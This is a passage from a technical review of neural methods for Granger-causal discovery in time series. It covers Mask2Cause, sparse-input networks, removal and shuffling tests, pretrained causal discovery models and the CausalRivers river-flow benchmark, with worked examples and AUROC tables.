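$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}}+\frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\hat A_{ij}.$$

With ten series and λ = 0.02, the value used on Lorenz-96, closing one gate reduces the penalty by about 0.0002. The forecasting loss is an average over ten standardised series, so keeping a gate open lowers the total loss if the cause explains at least 0.2 per cent of its target's variance. The penalty therefore allows much weaker causes than the permutation test of 2019, which requires a cause to account for about a tenth of the explained variance. The penalty excludes the gates from each series to itself, which normally stay open.

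After training, applying a cut-off to the matrix gives the graph. To compute benchmark scores that need a definite graph, Muhammad and colleagues keep as many arrows as the true graph contains. For real data, they suggest sorting the gates into two clusters.

When Muhammad and colleagues gave each layer its own matrix and averaged the matrices afterwards, instead of sharing one matrix across layers, the mean AUROC on CausalTime fell from 0.81 to 0.66. But the shared matrix limits the method to one graph for the whole record, which is why Wang and colleagues prefer ordinary attention. Mask2Cause's gates stay fixed from hour to hour, although the weights behind an open gate can still change.

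### Causes that change only the spread

A forecaster trained on squared error misses causes that change only the spread of a series, such as wind that makes waves and so scatters a water gauge's readings. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in calm hours and 9 in windy hours, and half of the hours are windy. The best forecast of the level is the same in both conditions, so the average squared error is 5 whether or not the network has the wind record. A gate for wind would add a penalty to the training loss without reducing this error.

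Mask2Cause can avoid this by forecasting a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ along with the mean $\hat\mu$. It then minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one reading x is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac12\log\hat\sigma^2+\frac{(x-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalises a forecast variance that is too large, and the second penalises one that is too small. In the example, a network without the wind record does best by always forecasting a variance of 5. A network with the record can forecast 1 or 9 as appropriate.

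| Records used | Average squared error | Average Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without wind | 5 | 1.30 |
| With wind | 5 | 1.05 |

Opening the gate therefore lowers the Gaussian loss. Muhammad and colleagues prove more generally that leaving out a series raises the best possible squared error only if the series changes the conditional mean, while it raises the best possible Gaussian loss if the series changes either the conditional mean or the conditional variance. The result holds even if the data are not Gaussian.

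Mask2Cause was tested on ten series simulated for 5,000 steps, with 27 of the 90 possible arrows between different series. In one version of the data, each series affected its own mean, but arrows between series changed only the variance. Here it scored 1.000 with the Gaussian loss and 0.521 with squared error. Both models use the same attention and gates, so the loss function accounts for the difference. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) describes another forecaster with a learned graph, trained on squared error and a sparsity penalty. By the same argument, this forecaster should also miss causes that affect only the variance.

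The perfect score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. The simulation draws Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the past, exactly as the forecaster assumes. Muhammad and colleagues used a single simulated data set for each mixture of arrows, so their repeated runs varied only the training. In an earlier version of the study, the corresponding scores were 0.73 and 0.55, a much smaller gap. On data from a different group's simulator, where neural networks determine the means and the noise also depends on the past, single runs with the Gaussian loss had AUROCs of 0.94 for five series and 0.90 for forty, while F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67.

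Muhammad and colleagues found no real data set with a known graph of this kind, so they offer indirect evidence from temperature records of an electricity transformer. When they restricted a forecaster to the causes in the Gaussian version's graph, its squared error was 0.169, compared with 0.174 for the squared-error version's graph and 0.179 with all inputs. Random graphs of matching density gave 0.178 and 0.182. They call the results suggestive and note that the differences are small. Better forecasts would show only that the selected series are useful for prediction, which they can be without being causes.

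### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

The table gives AUROC on simulated systems, the CausalTime data and five simulated gene networks. cMLP is the perceptron that learns to ignore some of its inputs.

| Data | 2019 framework | CausalFormer | cMLP | Mask2Cause, squared error | Mask2Cause, Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, less chaotic, 250 steps | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
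| Lorenz-96, strongly chaotic, 250 steps | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Linear, 500 steps | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Air quality | 0.41 | – | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Traffic | 0.50 | – | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 0.63 | – | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| *E. coli* genes, network 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| *E. coli* genes, network 2 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
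| Yeast genes, network 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Yeast genes, network 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Yeast genes, network 3 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

On Lorenz-96 and the linear system, Mask2Cause recovers almost the whole graph and clearly beats both earlier attention-based methods. The published F1 scores imply that the Lorenz-96 evaluation includes self-arrows, whose gates the network holds open by design. Self-arrows make up 10 of the 40 true arrows, so ranking the rest at random would give an AUROC of 0.625. But Mask2Cause's scores are so close to 1 that it must also rank the other arrows nearly perfectly.

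The CausalTime results are less one-sided. Wang and colleagues used a transformer's gradients to extract the causal graph. Mask2Cause does much better than that transformer only on the medical data, where their perceptron came close to Mask2Cause. Building the graph into attention therefore has no consistent advantage over extracting it afterwards, at least on these three data sets, though the two groups tuned their networks separately.

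On the five gene networks, every method is close to chance on at least some. Each network has 100 genes and only 46 recordings of 21 steps, and Muhammad and colleagues present them as a stress test. The settings they chose varied widely. For the Gaussian version, the sparsity penalty λ ranged from 0.001 to 1, and training ran for 2 to 35 passes through the data. A biologist with one unlabelled recording would have little basis for choosing these values. CausalFormer ran with its published settings where those existed.

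Larger systems need more data. With 100 series and 1,000 steps, AUROC was 0.95 and 0.88 on the two versions of Lorenz-96 and 0.87 on the linear system. With 5,000 steps, it rose to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93. Muhammad and colleagues consider the rise consistent with the learned matrix converging to the true graph, but state that they have no proof that it does.

The Gaussian loss did worse than squared error on the air quality data, the medical data and two of the yeast networks. Estimating a variance requires more data, and a few extreme values can inflate the estimate enough to obscure the other signals. Muhammad and colleagues recommend squared error for short records or when the rolling variance of the series looks constant.

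### Routes around a closed gate

Muhammad and colleagues built the graph into the forecaster because they distrust explanations extracted after training. Their case is strongest for a network with one attention layer. If a gate in such a network were exactly zero and δ negligible, the forecast could not depend on the series that gate controls, and no further test would be needed to confirm it. An open gate is weaker evidence that the forecast depends on the series, since the network may still give it little attention or a value vector near zero.

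Trained gates do not close completely, though. On Lorenz-96, they averaged 0.51 for true arrows and 0.16 for absent ones, and on the linear system 0.49 and 0.21. The network can also compensate for a low gate. Cutting a gate from 0.5 to 0.05 while raising the matching query-key score by 2.3 leaves the attention weight unchanged, because $e^{2.3}$ is about 10. This exchange also lowers the penalty, which depends on the gate and not on the score. The network can therefore rely heavily on a series whose gate is small. On Lorenz-96, the ranking of the arrows still stayed perfect for λ from 0.0001 to 0.1.

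A second attention layer lets information reach one item through another, which can also defeat a user's mask. In the valley, the gates from rain to the upstream item and from the upstream item to the downstream item are open, so the downstream item can receive the rain data through the upstream one. The gate from rain to the downstream item could then close, which would lower the penalty. The graph would lose the arrow for the storm drains, even though the forecast still used the rain that came through them.

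Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They argue that it can matter only where the true graph contains parallel paths, as the valley does, and that the network will not use the detour for two reasons. The intermediate item would have to carry another series' signal as well as its own, which would worsen its forecast. The network also could not easily separate the two signals, because all items share the same later layers.

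These arguments make the detour less likely but don't rule it out. The upstream item has to include the rain anyway for its own forecast, so carrying it should take little extra space. Space is not obviously scarce either, since in the linear and most of the Lorenz-96 experiments, an item of 32 or 64 numbers represented a history of only one to three values. The restriction to parallel paths is also doubtful. Suppose rain drives both gauges but the upstream level has no effect downstream. The network could open the gate from the upstream item to the downstream item instead of the gate from rain. The penalty would be the same, and the graph would contain a false arrow from the upstream level in place of the true one from rain.

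The experimental part of their answer is more convincing. They fixed the gates of a trained design to the true graph, then removed one direct arrow per series, leaving an indirect route open. They did this on Lorenz-96 and on a purpose-built linear system. In both, removing the arrows raised the forecast error by far more than it lowered the penalty, which fell by about 0.002 for ten arrows on Lorenz-96. They also stacked up to 20 layers and found little or no loss of accuracy in the graph.

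Both results concern whether optimisation favours the correct arrows, not how much information still passes through a nearly closed gate. An analyst could check for this leakage by changing one series' history and seeing whether the forecast changes for a target whose gate to that series is low. This check would be quick, but it would still be a separate explanation. The alternative is to remove the route for leakage by using separate source and target items, as Huang and colleagues do.

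### Hidden confounders and missing delays

Gates cannot be used to distinguish a cause from a variable that helps prediction only because it reflects an unrecorded cause. In the gust example, training would open the gate from station Y to station X. Muhammad and colleagues assume that no such confounders exist and list them as a limitation. In their simulations, hidden confounding raised the gates in linear data but hardly raised them in Lorenz-96. The simulations cover too few systems to show which response is typical.

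The graph also doesn't show delays. Mask2Cause compresses the whole history of a series into one item before attention begins, then applies a single gate to all of it. This limits computation, so lengthening the window from 5 steps to 2,000 only about doubles the number of operations for ten series. It also helps the method tolerate windows that are too long. On the less chaotic Lorenz-96, AUROC stays at 0.99 or above for windows of up to 50 steps. But for the valley, the graph could show at most that rain affects the downstream level, without the one-hour delay that points to the storm drains. To recover that delay, an analyst would have to alter the rainfall hour by hour or follow the gradients back to the input, which again means explaining the network after training.

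## Networks without attention: sparse inputs and removal tests

Attention may not be the cause of the problems with raw attention weights and leaking gates. Any deep network mixes its inputs, and any forecasting model can rely on a series that is not a cause. Methods without attention help to tell these explanations apart. Some disconnect a network from the series it does not need, and others remove or shuffle a series and measure how much worse the forecast becomes.

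### Cutting a series off at the input

*Neural Granger Causality* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2018) trains a separate network for each target series. It uses a perceptron (cMLP) and a recurrent network (cLSTM), both of which appear in the CausalFormer comparison. In a shared network, all targets depend on the same hidden layers, so it is hard to state a condition on the weights that lets rain affect one gauge but not another.

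The perceptron's first layer multiplies every past value by a weight for each hidden unit. With 100 hidden units and a five-hour window, 500 weights connect the rainfall record to the network for the upstream level. Tank and colleagues treat these weights as one group and penalise the length of each group:

$$\sum_t (x_{i,t}-\hat x_{i,t})^2+\lambda\sum_j \lVert W_j\rVert$$

Here $W_j$ contains all the first-layer weights on series j, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. After each training step of size γ, a second step shortens every group:

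$$W_j\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\gamma\lambda}{\lVert W_j\rVert}\right)W_j$$

If γλ is 0.01, a group of length 0.05 shrinks to 0.04, while a group of length 0.008 becomes exactly zero. The group for a useful series stays above zero because training lengthens it again.

A variant of the penalty penalizes weights on older values more heavily, so that all weights beyond some lag become zero. It identifies the longest delay at which a series matters, but not each relevant delay separately. It also makes accuracy less sensitive to the window length. When Tank and colleagues widened the window from 5 to 20 steps on Lorenz-96, AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.805 with the plain penalty, but only from 0.955 to 0.952 with the variant.

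### What zero and nonzero weights prove

The rainfall record can affect the forecast only through its first-layer weights. If those weights are all exactly zero, the forecast cannot depend on the record, just as with a fully closed gate in a one-layer Mask2Cause. Zero weights do not prove that rain has no effect on the river, since a large enough λ would also set a real cause's weights to zero.

A nonzero weight is less conclusive than a zero weight, because later layers may cancel an input's effect. For example, two hidden units might both copy the rainfall, and the next layer might subtract one from the other. Tank and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect the penalty to discourage it, since setting the useless weights to zero would lower the penalty without changing the forecast.

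The size of a nonzero weight is also hard to interpret. Poonia, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs*, point out that later layers can amplify a signal that the first layer shrinks. A first-layer weight of 0.01 followed by a weight of 100 has the same effect as two weights of 1, but incurs a smaller penalty because only the first layer is penalised. A user who treats every weight below 0.05 as zero would then delete a series that the forecast depends on. Networks trained with ordinary optimisers such as Adam need such a threshold. The shortening step of Tank and colleagues avoids the need for one by producing exact zeros.

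Even with exact zeros, the user must choose λ, which determines how many arrows the graph has. Tank and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which selects the value that forecasts best on held-out data, but that value might not give the most accurate graph.

### Sparse inputs compared with attention and retraining

Tank and colleagues compared their networks with two recurrent networks that had no sparsity penalty. They took the first network's graph from its average attention weights. For the second, they trained a new network without each series in turn and measured the rise in error. The table gives AUROC for 20 series of 1,000 steps.

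| Data | cMLP | cLSTM | Attention weights | Leave out and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, less chaotic | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.855 | 0.501 |
| Lorenz-96, more chaotic | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.690 | 0.511 |
| Linear, one lag | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.604 | 0.505 |
| Linear, two lags | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.550 | 0.500 |

Attention did much worse than sparse inputs, but leaving out a series and retraining did worse still, at the level of chance. Avoiding attention is therefore not enough to obtain a good graph. The table does not show that attention caused the lower scores in its column, because the sparsity penalty also protects the cMLP and cLSTM from overfitting, a protection the other two networks lacked.

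Tank and colleagues attribute the failure of retraining to overfitting and redundancy, where the remaining series can replace the one left out. Overfitting is the more likely reason on the linear data. Each true coefficient is 0.1, so if the series have similar variances, losing a cause raises the best possible error by only about 1 per cent. Two networks trained from different random starts on 1,000 steps could easily differ in error by more than that.

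A more powerful forecaster does not reliably improve the graph either. Poonia and colleagues replaced the cLSTM's recurrent network with the newer xLSTM and learned the penalty strength for each series during training. With 250 steps of the less chaotic Lorenz-96 data, their model had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.866 for the cMLP. On the more chaotic data, its AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.840 for the cMLP.

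Training a separate network for each series takes more computation as the number of series grows, because each new series requires another network and adds inputs to all the existing ones. With 100 hidden units per perceptron and a five-step window, going from 20 series to 100 raises the total number of first-layer weights from 200,000 to 5 million. Retraining without each series takes even more computation, because 100 series require 100 full networks and 9,900 networks with one series left out.

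### Removing a series from one joint network

In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) train one network to forecast all the series, without a sparsity penalty. They accept that the weights of a joint network are hard to interpret. Because Granger's definition concerns forecasts, they instead infer the graph by comparing the network's errors on test data with and without the past of each series. To remove a series, they set its past values to zero.

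The network uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units. Sultan and Ombao keep dropout on after training, so that repeated forecasts from the same data differ. For each random pattern of hidden units, they compute the error in forecasting series j with all series present and again with series i removed. One of their scores for the arrow from i to j is the share of patterns in which removing i increases this error.

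This share measures how consistently the error rises, not how far. If removing a series raised the error from 1.00 to 1.01 in every pattern, the share would be 1, just as it would if the error rose from 1 to 5 in every pattern. The share is also not the probability that the arrow is real, since every pattern uses the same test data and the same trained weights.

Sultan and Ombao simulated three structures, each with three series of 1,000 steps. The structures were the fork, the v-structure (which they call a collider) and a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C. Causes act through the size of their values, regardless of sign, and a removal test can detect such effects.

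| Structure | AUROC, mean and standard deviation over three data sets |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.88 ± 0.18 |
| Fork | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Collider | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

These are good scores on very small problems. A chain has two true arrows and four false ones between different series, so there are only eight ways to compare a true arrow with a false one. Two data sets with perfect scores and a third with five of the eight comparisons correct would give exactly the mean and spread in the table. The chain is the only one of the three structures with an indirect cause, which may explain the errors.

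On larger systems, Sultan and Ombao compared three ways of training the network to forecast: without input dropout, with whole series randomly removed, and with both complete and reduced inputs. They conclude that a network can learn the graph without input dropout, provided it has dropout in its hidden layers and a penalty on large weights. The paper reports this comparison only in plots, averaged over four runs on linear data and two on Lorenz-96.

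### Links that change over time

*UnCLe* (Bi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a removal test to follow causal links as they change. Its network converts each series separately into about 20 signals, called channels, using the same convolutional weights for every series. In each channel, a matrix with one number for every ordered pair of series then forecasts the next step, and a final network converts the forecasts back into the original quantities. Information can pass between series only through the matrices. With 20 channels, 100 series need 200,000 matrix entries, far fewer than the 5 million first-layer weights of separate perceptrons. Both numbers still grow with the square of the number of series.

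UnCLe applies the shuffle of the 2019 permutation test to every series, with no earlier selection of candidates, and records the rise in error at every time step:

$$\Delta_{j\to i,t}=\max\left(0,\;\text{error}_{i,t}\text{ with } j \text{ shuffled}-\text{error}_{i,t}\right)$$

Averaging over time gives a single graph. A quicker read-out ignores the errors and averages the size of the matrix entries across channels. The table compares the two read-outs on the same trained networks, and the last column shows the best of nine other methods. The scores are AUROC and exclude arrows from a series to itself.

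| Data | Shuffling | Matrix entries | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, 20 series, less chaotic | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Lorenz-96, 20 series, more chaotic | 0.940 | 0.871 | 0.894 |
| Lorenz-96, 100 series | 0.922 | 0.865 | 0.885 |
| Eight nonlinear series | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Simulated finance | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| Simulated brain imaging | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.813 |

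Shuffling did better than the matrix entries on every data set, and clearly better on the two harder versions of Lorenz-96. This is the most direct evidence that weights are also an incomplete explanation in networks without attention. The comparison with other methods is less reliable, because Bi and colleagues chose every method's settings to maximise AUROC, which requires knowing the true graph.

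But shuffling does not work on every forecaster. When Bi and colleagues removed the matrices and let the convolutional networks mix the series directly, AUROC fell below 0.5.

One test of UnCLe on links that change over time used two simulated series that affect each other one step later. Every 400 steps, the effect of Y on X switches between 0.8 and 0.2, and the effect of X on Y switches between 0.1 and 0.7. UnCLe's scores, once smoothed over time, followed every change in which effect was stronger. GVAR, a network that computes new autoregressive coefficients at each step, never detected a change.

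The changing scores need not mean that the network itself uses Y differently over time. Suppose it always forecasts X as c times the last value of Y, while the true coefficient is a and Y has variance v. Shuffling Y then raises the expected error, before negative changes are set to zero, by

$$(a^2+c^2)v-(a-c)^2v=2acv.$$

With c fixed at 0.5, the rise is 0.8v when a is 0.8 and 0.2v when a is 0.2. The score changes because the actual effect of Y changed, although the network's dependence on Y stayed the same. If the effect changed sign for a while, shuffling would on average improve the forecast during that time, and a real link could look weak or absent.

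On a harder simulation of eight series, in which two pairs reverse direction every 500 steps, UnCLe had an AUROC of 0.921, against 0.905 for the best possible fixed graph. But the fixed graph had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (0.799 against 0.633), a measure that penalises false arrows near the top of the ranking more heavily. UnCLe's advantage from tracking the changes is therefore uncertain.

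### Two inputs with the same information

Redundancy and unfamiliar inputs limit removal tests on any network. Suppose two rain gauges, A and B, always give the same reading, with an average of zero and a variance of 4. The upstream level two hours later equals that reading plus noise of variance 1. The forecasts ½A + ½B, A, and 2A − B then agree on all possible records. The table gives their average squared errors after various changes.

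| Change | ½A + ½B | A | 2A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to zero | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| B set to zero | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| A shuffled | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| B shuffled | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Both set to zero | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A left out, network retrained | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the network that averages the gauges, removing either one raises the error by 1, although losing all the rain information raises it by 4. In the network that computes 2A − B, removing A gives an error of 17, compared with 5 from ignoring rain altogether. The gauges always agreed in training, so the data did not determine how the network should respond when they disagreed.

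Requiring sparse inputs does not determine which gauge to include either. If the network divides its first-layer weights for rain between A and B, the lengths of the two groups add up to the length of one group containing all the weights. The penalty is therefore the same whether the graph has an arrow from A, from B or from both.

Bi and colleagues prefer shuffling a series to replacing it with zeros because shuffling preserves the distribution of its values. On the less chaotic Lorenz-96 data, AUROC was 0.999 with shuffling, 0.981 with added noise and 0.974 with zeros, but the confidence intervals overlap. In the gauge example, shuffling distorts the error more than zeros do.

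### Retraining and input dropout

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* therefore calls for fitting at least one more model to measure importance. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies this idea to classifiers by removing inputs from the data and retraining from a new random start. In a test with 16 inputs, 4 of them informative, accuracy stayed the same until 75 per cent of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too. Retraining took the most computation of any part of the procedure, which included five repetitions to allow for random variation.

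Retraining prevents unfamiliar inputs, but *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that the retrained network is not the one under analysis, so a result about one may not hold for the other. This matters less for a causal graph than for an explanation of a particular network, because Granger's definition requires comparing two separately trained forecasters. That comparison measures whether the series adds information, not whether the original network used it.

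Input dropout takes less computation because a single network learns to forecast with many different series missing. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that such a network, trained on squared error, approximates the average of the target given the remaining inputs. This holds if the missing inputs are chosen independently of the data and the network receives a list of them. In Sultan and Ombao's formula, the network receives only the zeros, so it would have to recognise a missing series from its run of zeros.

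With input dropout, redundancy can completely hide the influence of inputs in a removal test. If one of two redundant gauges were removed, a well-trained network of this kind would use the other, so the graph would have no arrow from either. Sultan and Ombao's linear simulations probably contain few series that can replace each other, so they provide little evidence about this case.

One remedy is to test redundant series together. *Redundant variables and Granger causality* (Angelini, de Tommaso and Marinazzo, 2009) groups the series to maximise the total measured influence on the target. *Synergetic and redundant information flow detected by unnormalized Granger causality* (2015) adds that merging series is justified only if the total rises. Removing both gauges together would show that the forecast depends on rain, but not which gauge supplied the information. Small differences between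 the series can also be enough to tell them apart. In *Neural Networks with Non-Uniform Embedding and Explicit Validation Phase* (2015), a neural Granger test on records of 2,500 steps found every link when there were ten or fewer redundant variables.

Redundancy can even hide a false arrow. *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks* (2014) describes a hidden source that reaches n recorded series after one step and a target after two, like the unrecorded gusts at the weather stations. If the source and all the noise terms have variance 1, the best forecast of the target from the n series has an error of 1 + 1/(n + 1). Leaving out one series raises the error from 1.5 to 2 when it is the only one, but only from 1.09 to 1.10 when there are ten. The paper treats the vanishing link as a failure and recommends also testing each series alone. Those tests would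 show that all ten series carry information about the target, but a causal graph drawn from them would have ten false arrows, because none of the series affects the target.

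## Pretrained networks that output the graph directly, and tests on real data

Each method so far fits a network to the series under study and then derives a graph from that network. In *Embracing the black box*, Stein, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2024) instead trained networks on thousands of simulated systems with known graphs. A trained network takes a new set of series and returns a graph in one pass, with no further fitting. Users have no forecast to interpret, but they also get no reason for any particular arrow. Whether to trust the network therefore depends on how often its arrows are right, and on what kind of data.

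### Training on systems with known graphs

A simulator draws a random graph and random equations for its arrows, then runs the equations to produce the series. The network receives only the series and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every possible arrow at every delay. For the valley's three records and delays of up to three hours, it outputs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 scores, including scores for arrows from a series to itself. The correct score is 1 for the three true arrows and 0 for the other 24.

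The loss for a score p is −ln p if the arrow exists and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A true arrow adds 0.11 to the loss if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1.

Stein, Shadaydeh and Denzler tried five designs, including recurrent networks and a transformer, with about 13,000 to 300 million parameters. In *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*, Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues trained transformers with 2.5 to 24 million parameters on 275,000 simulated systems of up to 12 series. Most of these systems had random equations, but 45,000 came from simulators fitted to real records of weather, electricity use and transport. In a smaller experiment, using fitted systems for a fifth of the training data raised AUROC on simulated brain imaging from 0.874 to 0.960.

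The last layers of these transformers compute the scores for the graph from a summary of the series and a table of correlations between every pair of series at each delay, not from the attention weights. Adding the table raised AUROC from 0.868 to 0.914 in one test. An extra loss term that pulls the scores towards the correlations raised it further to 0.926.

That term is odd in a causal method because it rewards correlation. In the valley, the upstream level has a correlation of 0.72 with the downstream level one hour earlier, although the downstream level does not cause the upstream one. The correlation for the true arrow, from the upstream to the downstream level, is only 0.45. The term therefore raises the false arrow's score more than the true one's. In this example the known graph outweighs the term if the network can tell the two cases apart. Where the network is unsure, the term favours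 the more correlated pair.

### Why no forecast remains to be explained

An arrow from X to Y in a pretrained discovery network's output represents only the claim that X causes Y. The network does not forecast Y, so an analyst cannot check whether a forecast of Y uses X. Chronos-2 is also pretrained, but it outputs forecasts, so Wang and colleagues had to extract a graph from it.

An analyst could compute the gradient of an arrow's score with respect to the rainfall record. That would show which hours of rain affected the score, but not why the network treats a pattern in those hours as evidence of a cause.

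Kougioulis and colleagues describe the score as an approximation to the probability that the arrow exists, given the data, for systems like those in training. The score therefore depends on the mix of training systems. A system in which weather station Y drives station X can produce exactly the same data as the earlier example of unrecorded gusts. Suppose that, among the training systems that produce such data, 95 per cent have a real arrow and 5 per cent have a hidden cause. The score that minimises the loss is then 0.95, whether or not Y drives X.

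Both studies trained their networks on systems without hidden causes, so the ideal score in this example would be 1. *FoundCause* (2026) presents a pretrained model for data with hidden confounders. Training on such data would lower the score, but how far it should fall depends on how common hidden confounders are in the user's field, which the simulations cannot show.

### Familiar and unfamiliar simulations

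Stein, Shadaydeh and Denzler's networks performed badly when trained on a single kind of system. With five linear series and 5,000 training systems, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63, while linear Granger analysis scored 1.00. Training on six kinds together worked much better, and the best transformer had an AUROC of 0.977 on new systems of the same kinds and 0.970 on systems with more noise and weaker effects.

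Those scores look less impressive given that the simplest alternative, ranking the arrows by lagged correlation alone, scored 0.958 and 0.948. These simulations evidently contained few cases in which correlation and causation differ, so they barely tested whether the network could distinguish them.

The tests of the large causal models were harder. The table gives the AUROC on the lagged graph for the best of the four model sizes and the best of PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and VARLiNGAM.

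| Test data | Best pretrained model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Random equations, as in training | 0.909 | 0.861 |
| Random equations, different simulator | 0.773 | 0.521 |
| Simulated brain imaging, five regions | 0.987 | 0.793 |
| Five coupled oscillators | 0.973 | 0.498 |
| Fitted to air quality records | 0.985 | 0.706 |
| Fitted to climate records | 0.989 | 0.938 |
| Fitted to electricity transformer records | 0.977 | 0.906 |
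| Fitted to power use records | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| Fitted to garment factory records | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Fitted to gearbox records | 0.999 | 0.995 |

The oscillator result is the strongest evidence that broad training generalizes, because the training data contained no oscillators. The 2024 transformer scored only 0.541 on them. In the original study, a network of a different design scored 0.954, but it had been trained on 50,000 simulations of the same oscillator model.

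The last six rows are weaker evidence than their labels suggest. To build these tests, Kougioulis and colleagues ran an existing discovery method on a real record, fitted equations to the inferred graph and generated new series from them. The graph is therefore true of the generated series but not necessarily of the factory or the gearbox. The same procedure produced 45,000 of the training systems, yet the pretrained models led by no more than 0.07 in five of the six rows.

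### Trusting a record instead of a reason

If a pretrained network has accurately recovered thousands of known graphs, that record is a reason to believe the next graph it outputs, even if no one can explain each arrow. A doctor can likewise rely on a blood test with known error rates without understanding its chemistry. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) appeals to a related principle in arguing for better benchmarks, the philosopher Michael Strevens's principle that scientists settle their disagreements by empirical tests.

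This argument is stronger than it may seem, because the explanations never established causes. In the gust example, the gradient described the forecaster perfectly, but the arrow was still false. A network's record of producing correct graphs is direct evidence about whether its arrows are true. Relying on that record also avoids the arbitrary choices in a read-out, such as how to average attention or where to shuffle an input.

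But an error rate applies only to cases like those it was measured on, so a network validated on simulations may fail on data from a real river. Stein, Shadaydeh and Denzler consider a network that works on any time series very likely impossible, and they assume that the training and test data share their general dynamics. Kougioulis and colleagues warn that their models do not detect when assumptions are violated, and that the output may then reflect the training data instead of the true causes.

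The 2024 study's two small tests on real data show how hard it is to judge whether a record applies. One used river flows, and the other used satellite data on aerosols and clouds, where the direction of the effect is known.

| Network | Rivers, AUROC | Aerosols and clouds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| One-directional recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Two-directional recurrent network | 0.50 | 0.79 |
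| Convolutional mixer | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Linear Granger analysis | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two networks that perfectly ranked the river arrows got the aerosol effect wrong almost every time. A user who chose a network for its results on rivers would have been badly misled about clouds and would have seen no warning in the output.

High average accuracy also does not show whether a particular arrow is correct. If each of 100 arrows has a 90 per cent chance of being true, about ten are false, but the average does not identify which. Suppose a network draws an arrow from the downstream gauge to the upstream one and a hydrologist objects. With a linear model, the analyst could point to the coefficient and ask which missing record might account for it. The pretrained network provides only a score. The analyst can add the rainfall record to see whether the arrow disappears, or reorder the series, which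 can change the graph because the output layer does not treat all positions alike. These checks may reveal that an arrow is unstable, but they do not explain why the network draws an arrow that survives them.

### Rivers with a known direction of flow

The CausalRivers benchmark tests methods on measured data, using a graph based on real rivers. Stein and colleagues collected flow measurements taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. In the graph, an arrow runs from each station to the next one downstream. They derived the arrows from the agencies' station data, remote sensing and Wikipedia pages about the rivers, then checked every arrow by hand.

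The data violate many standard assumptions. Rain falls on several stations at once and acts as a hidden confounder. Delays also change, because water moves faster when a river is high. The researchers drew thousands of small groups of stations from the eastern network, usually three or five stations each. Some groups are single chains. In others, they removed a station that feeds several of the remaining ones, which leaves a permanent hidden confounder.

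The comparison included four linear methods and two deep ones. The deep methods were the 2024 pretrained network and CDMI, which trains a forecaster, replaces one input with an artificial copy and examines the change in the errors. The comparison also included a simple rule that ignores timing and assumes that the river with the smaller average flow runs into the larger.

*Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later added a new pretrained network, PTCD, and two deep methods trained separately on each data set. The two deep methods were the 2019 attention-based framework and CUTS+, a graph network for large numbers of series. The table gives the average AUROC over ten collections of three-station and five-station groups, excluding self-arrows.

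| Method | All ten collections | Five stations, hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger analysis | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI, linear test | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Smaller river flows into larger | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| CDMI | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2019 framework | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| CUTS+ | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2024 transformer, original training | 0.64 | 0.56 |
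| 2024 transformer, as run by Ouyang and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| PTCD | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Linear Granger analysis beat every deep method that had no extra training on rivers. The 2019 framework was barely better than chance and far worse than the rule about river size. Stein and colleagues found no evidence that CDMI or the pretrained network outperformed linear methods, although both can represent nonlinear effects. The 2024 transformer originally scored 0.64, whereas the best transformer in that study had scored 0.97 on simulations, so strong results on simulated data may not carry over to real data.

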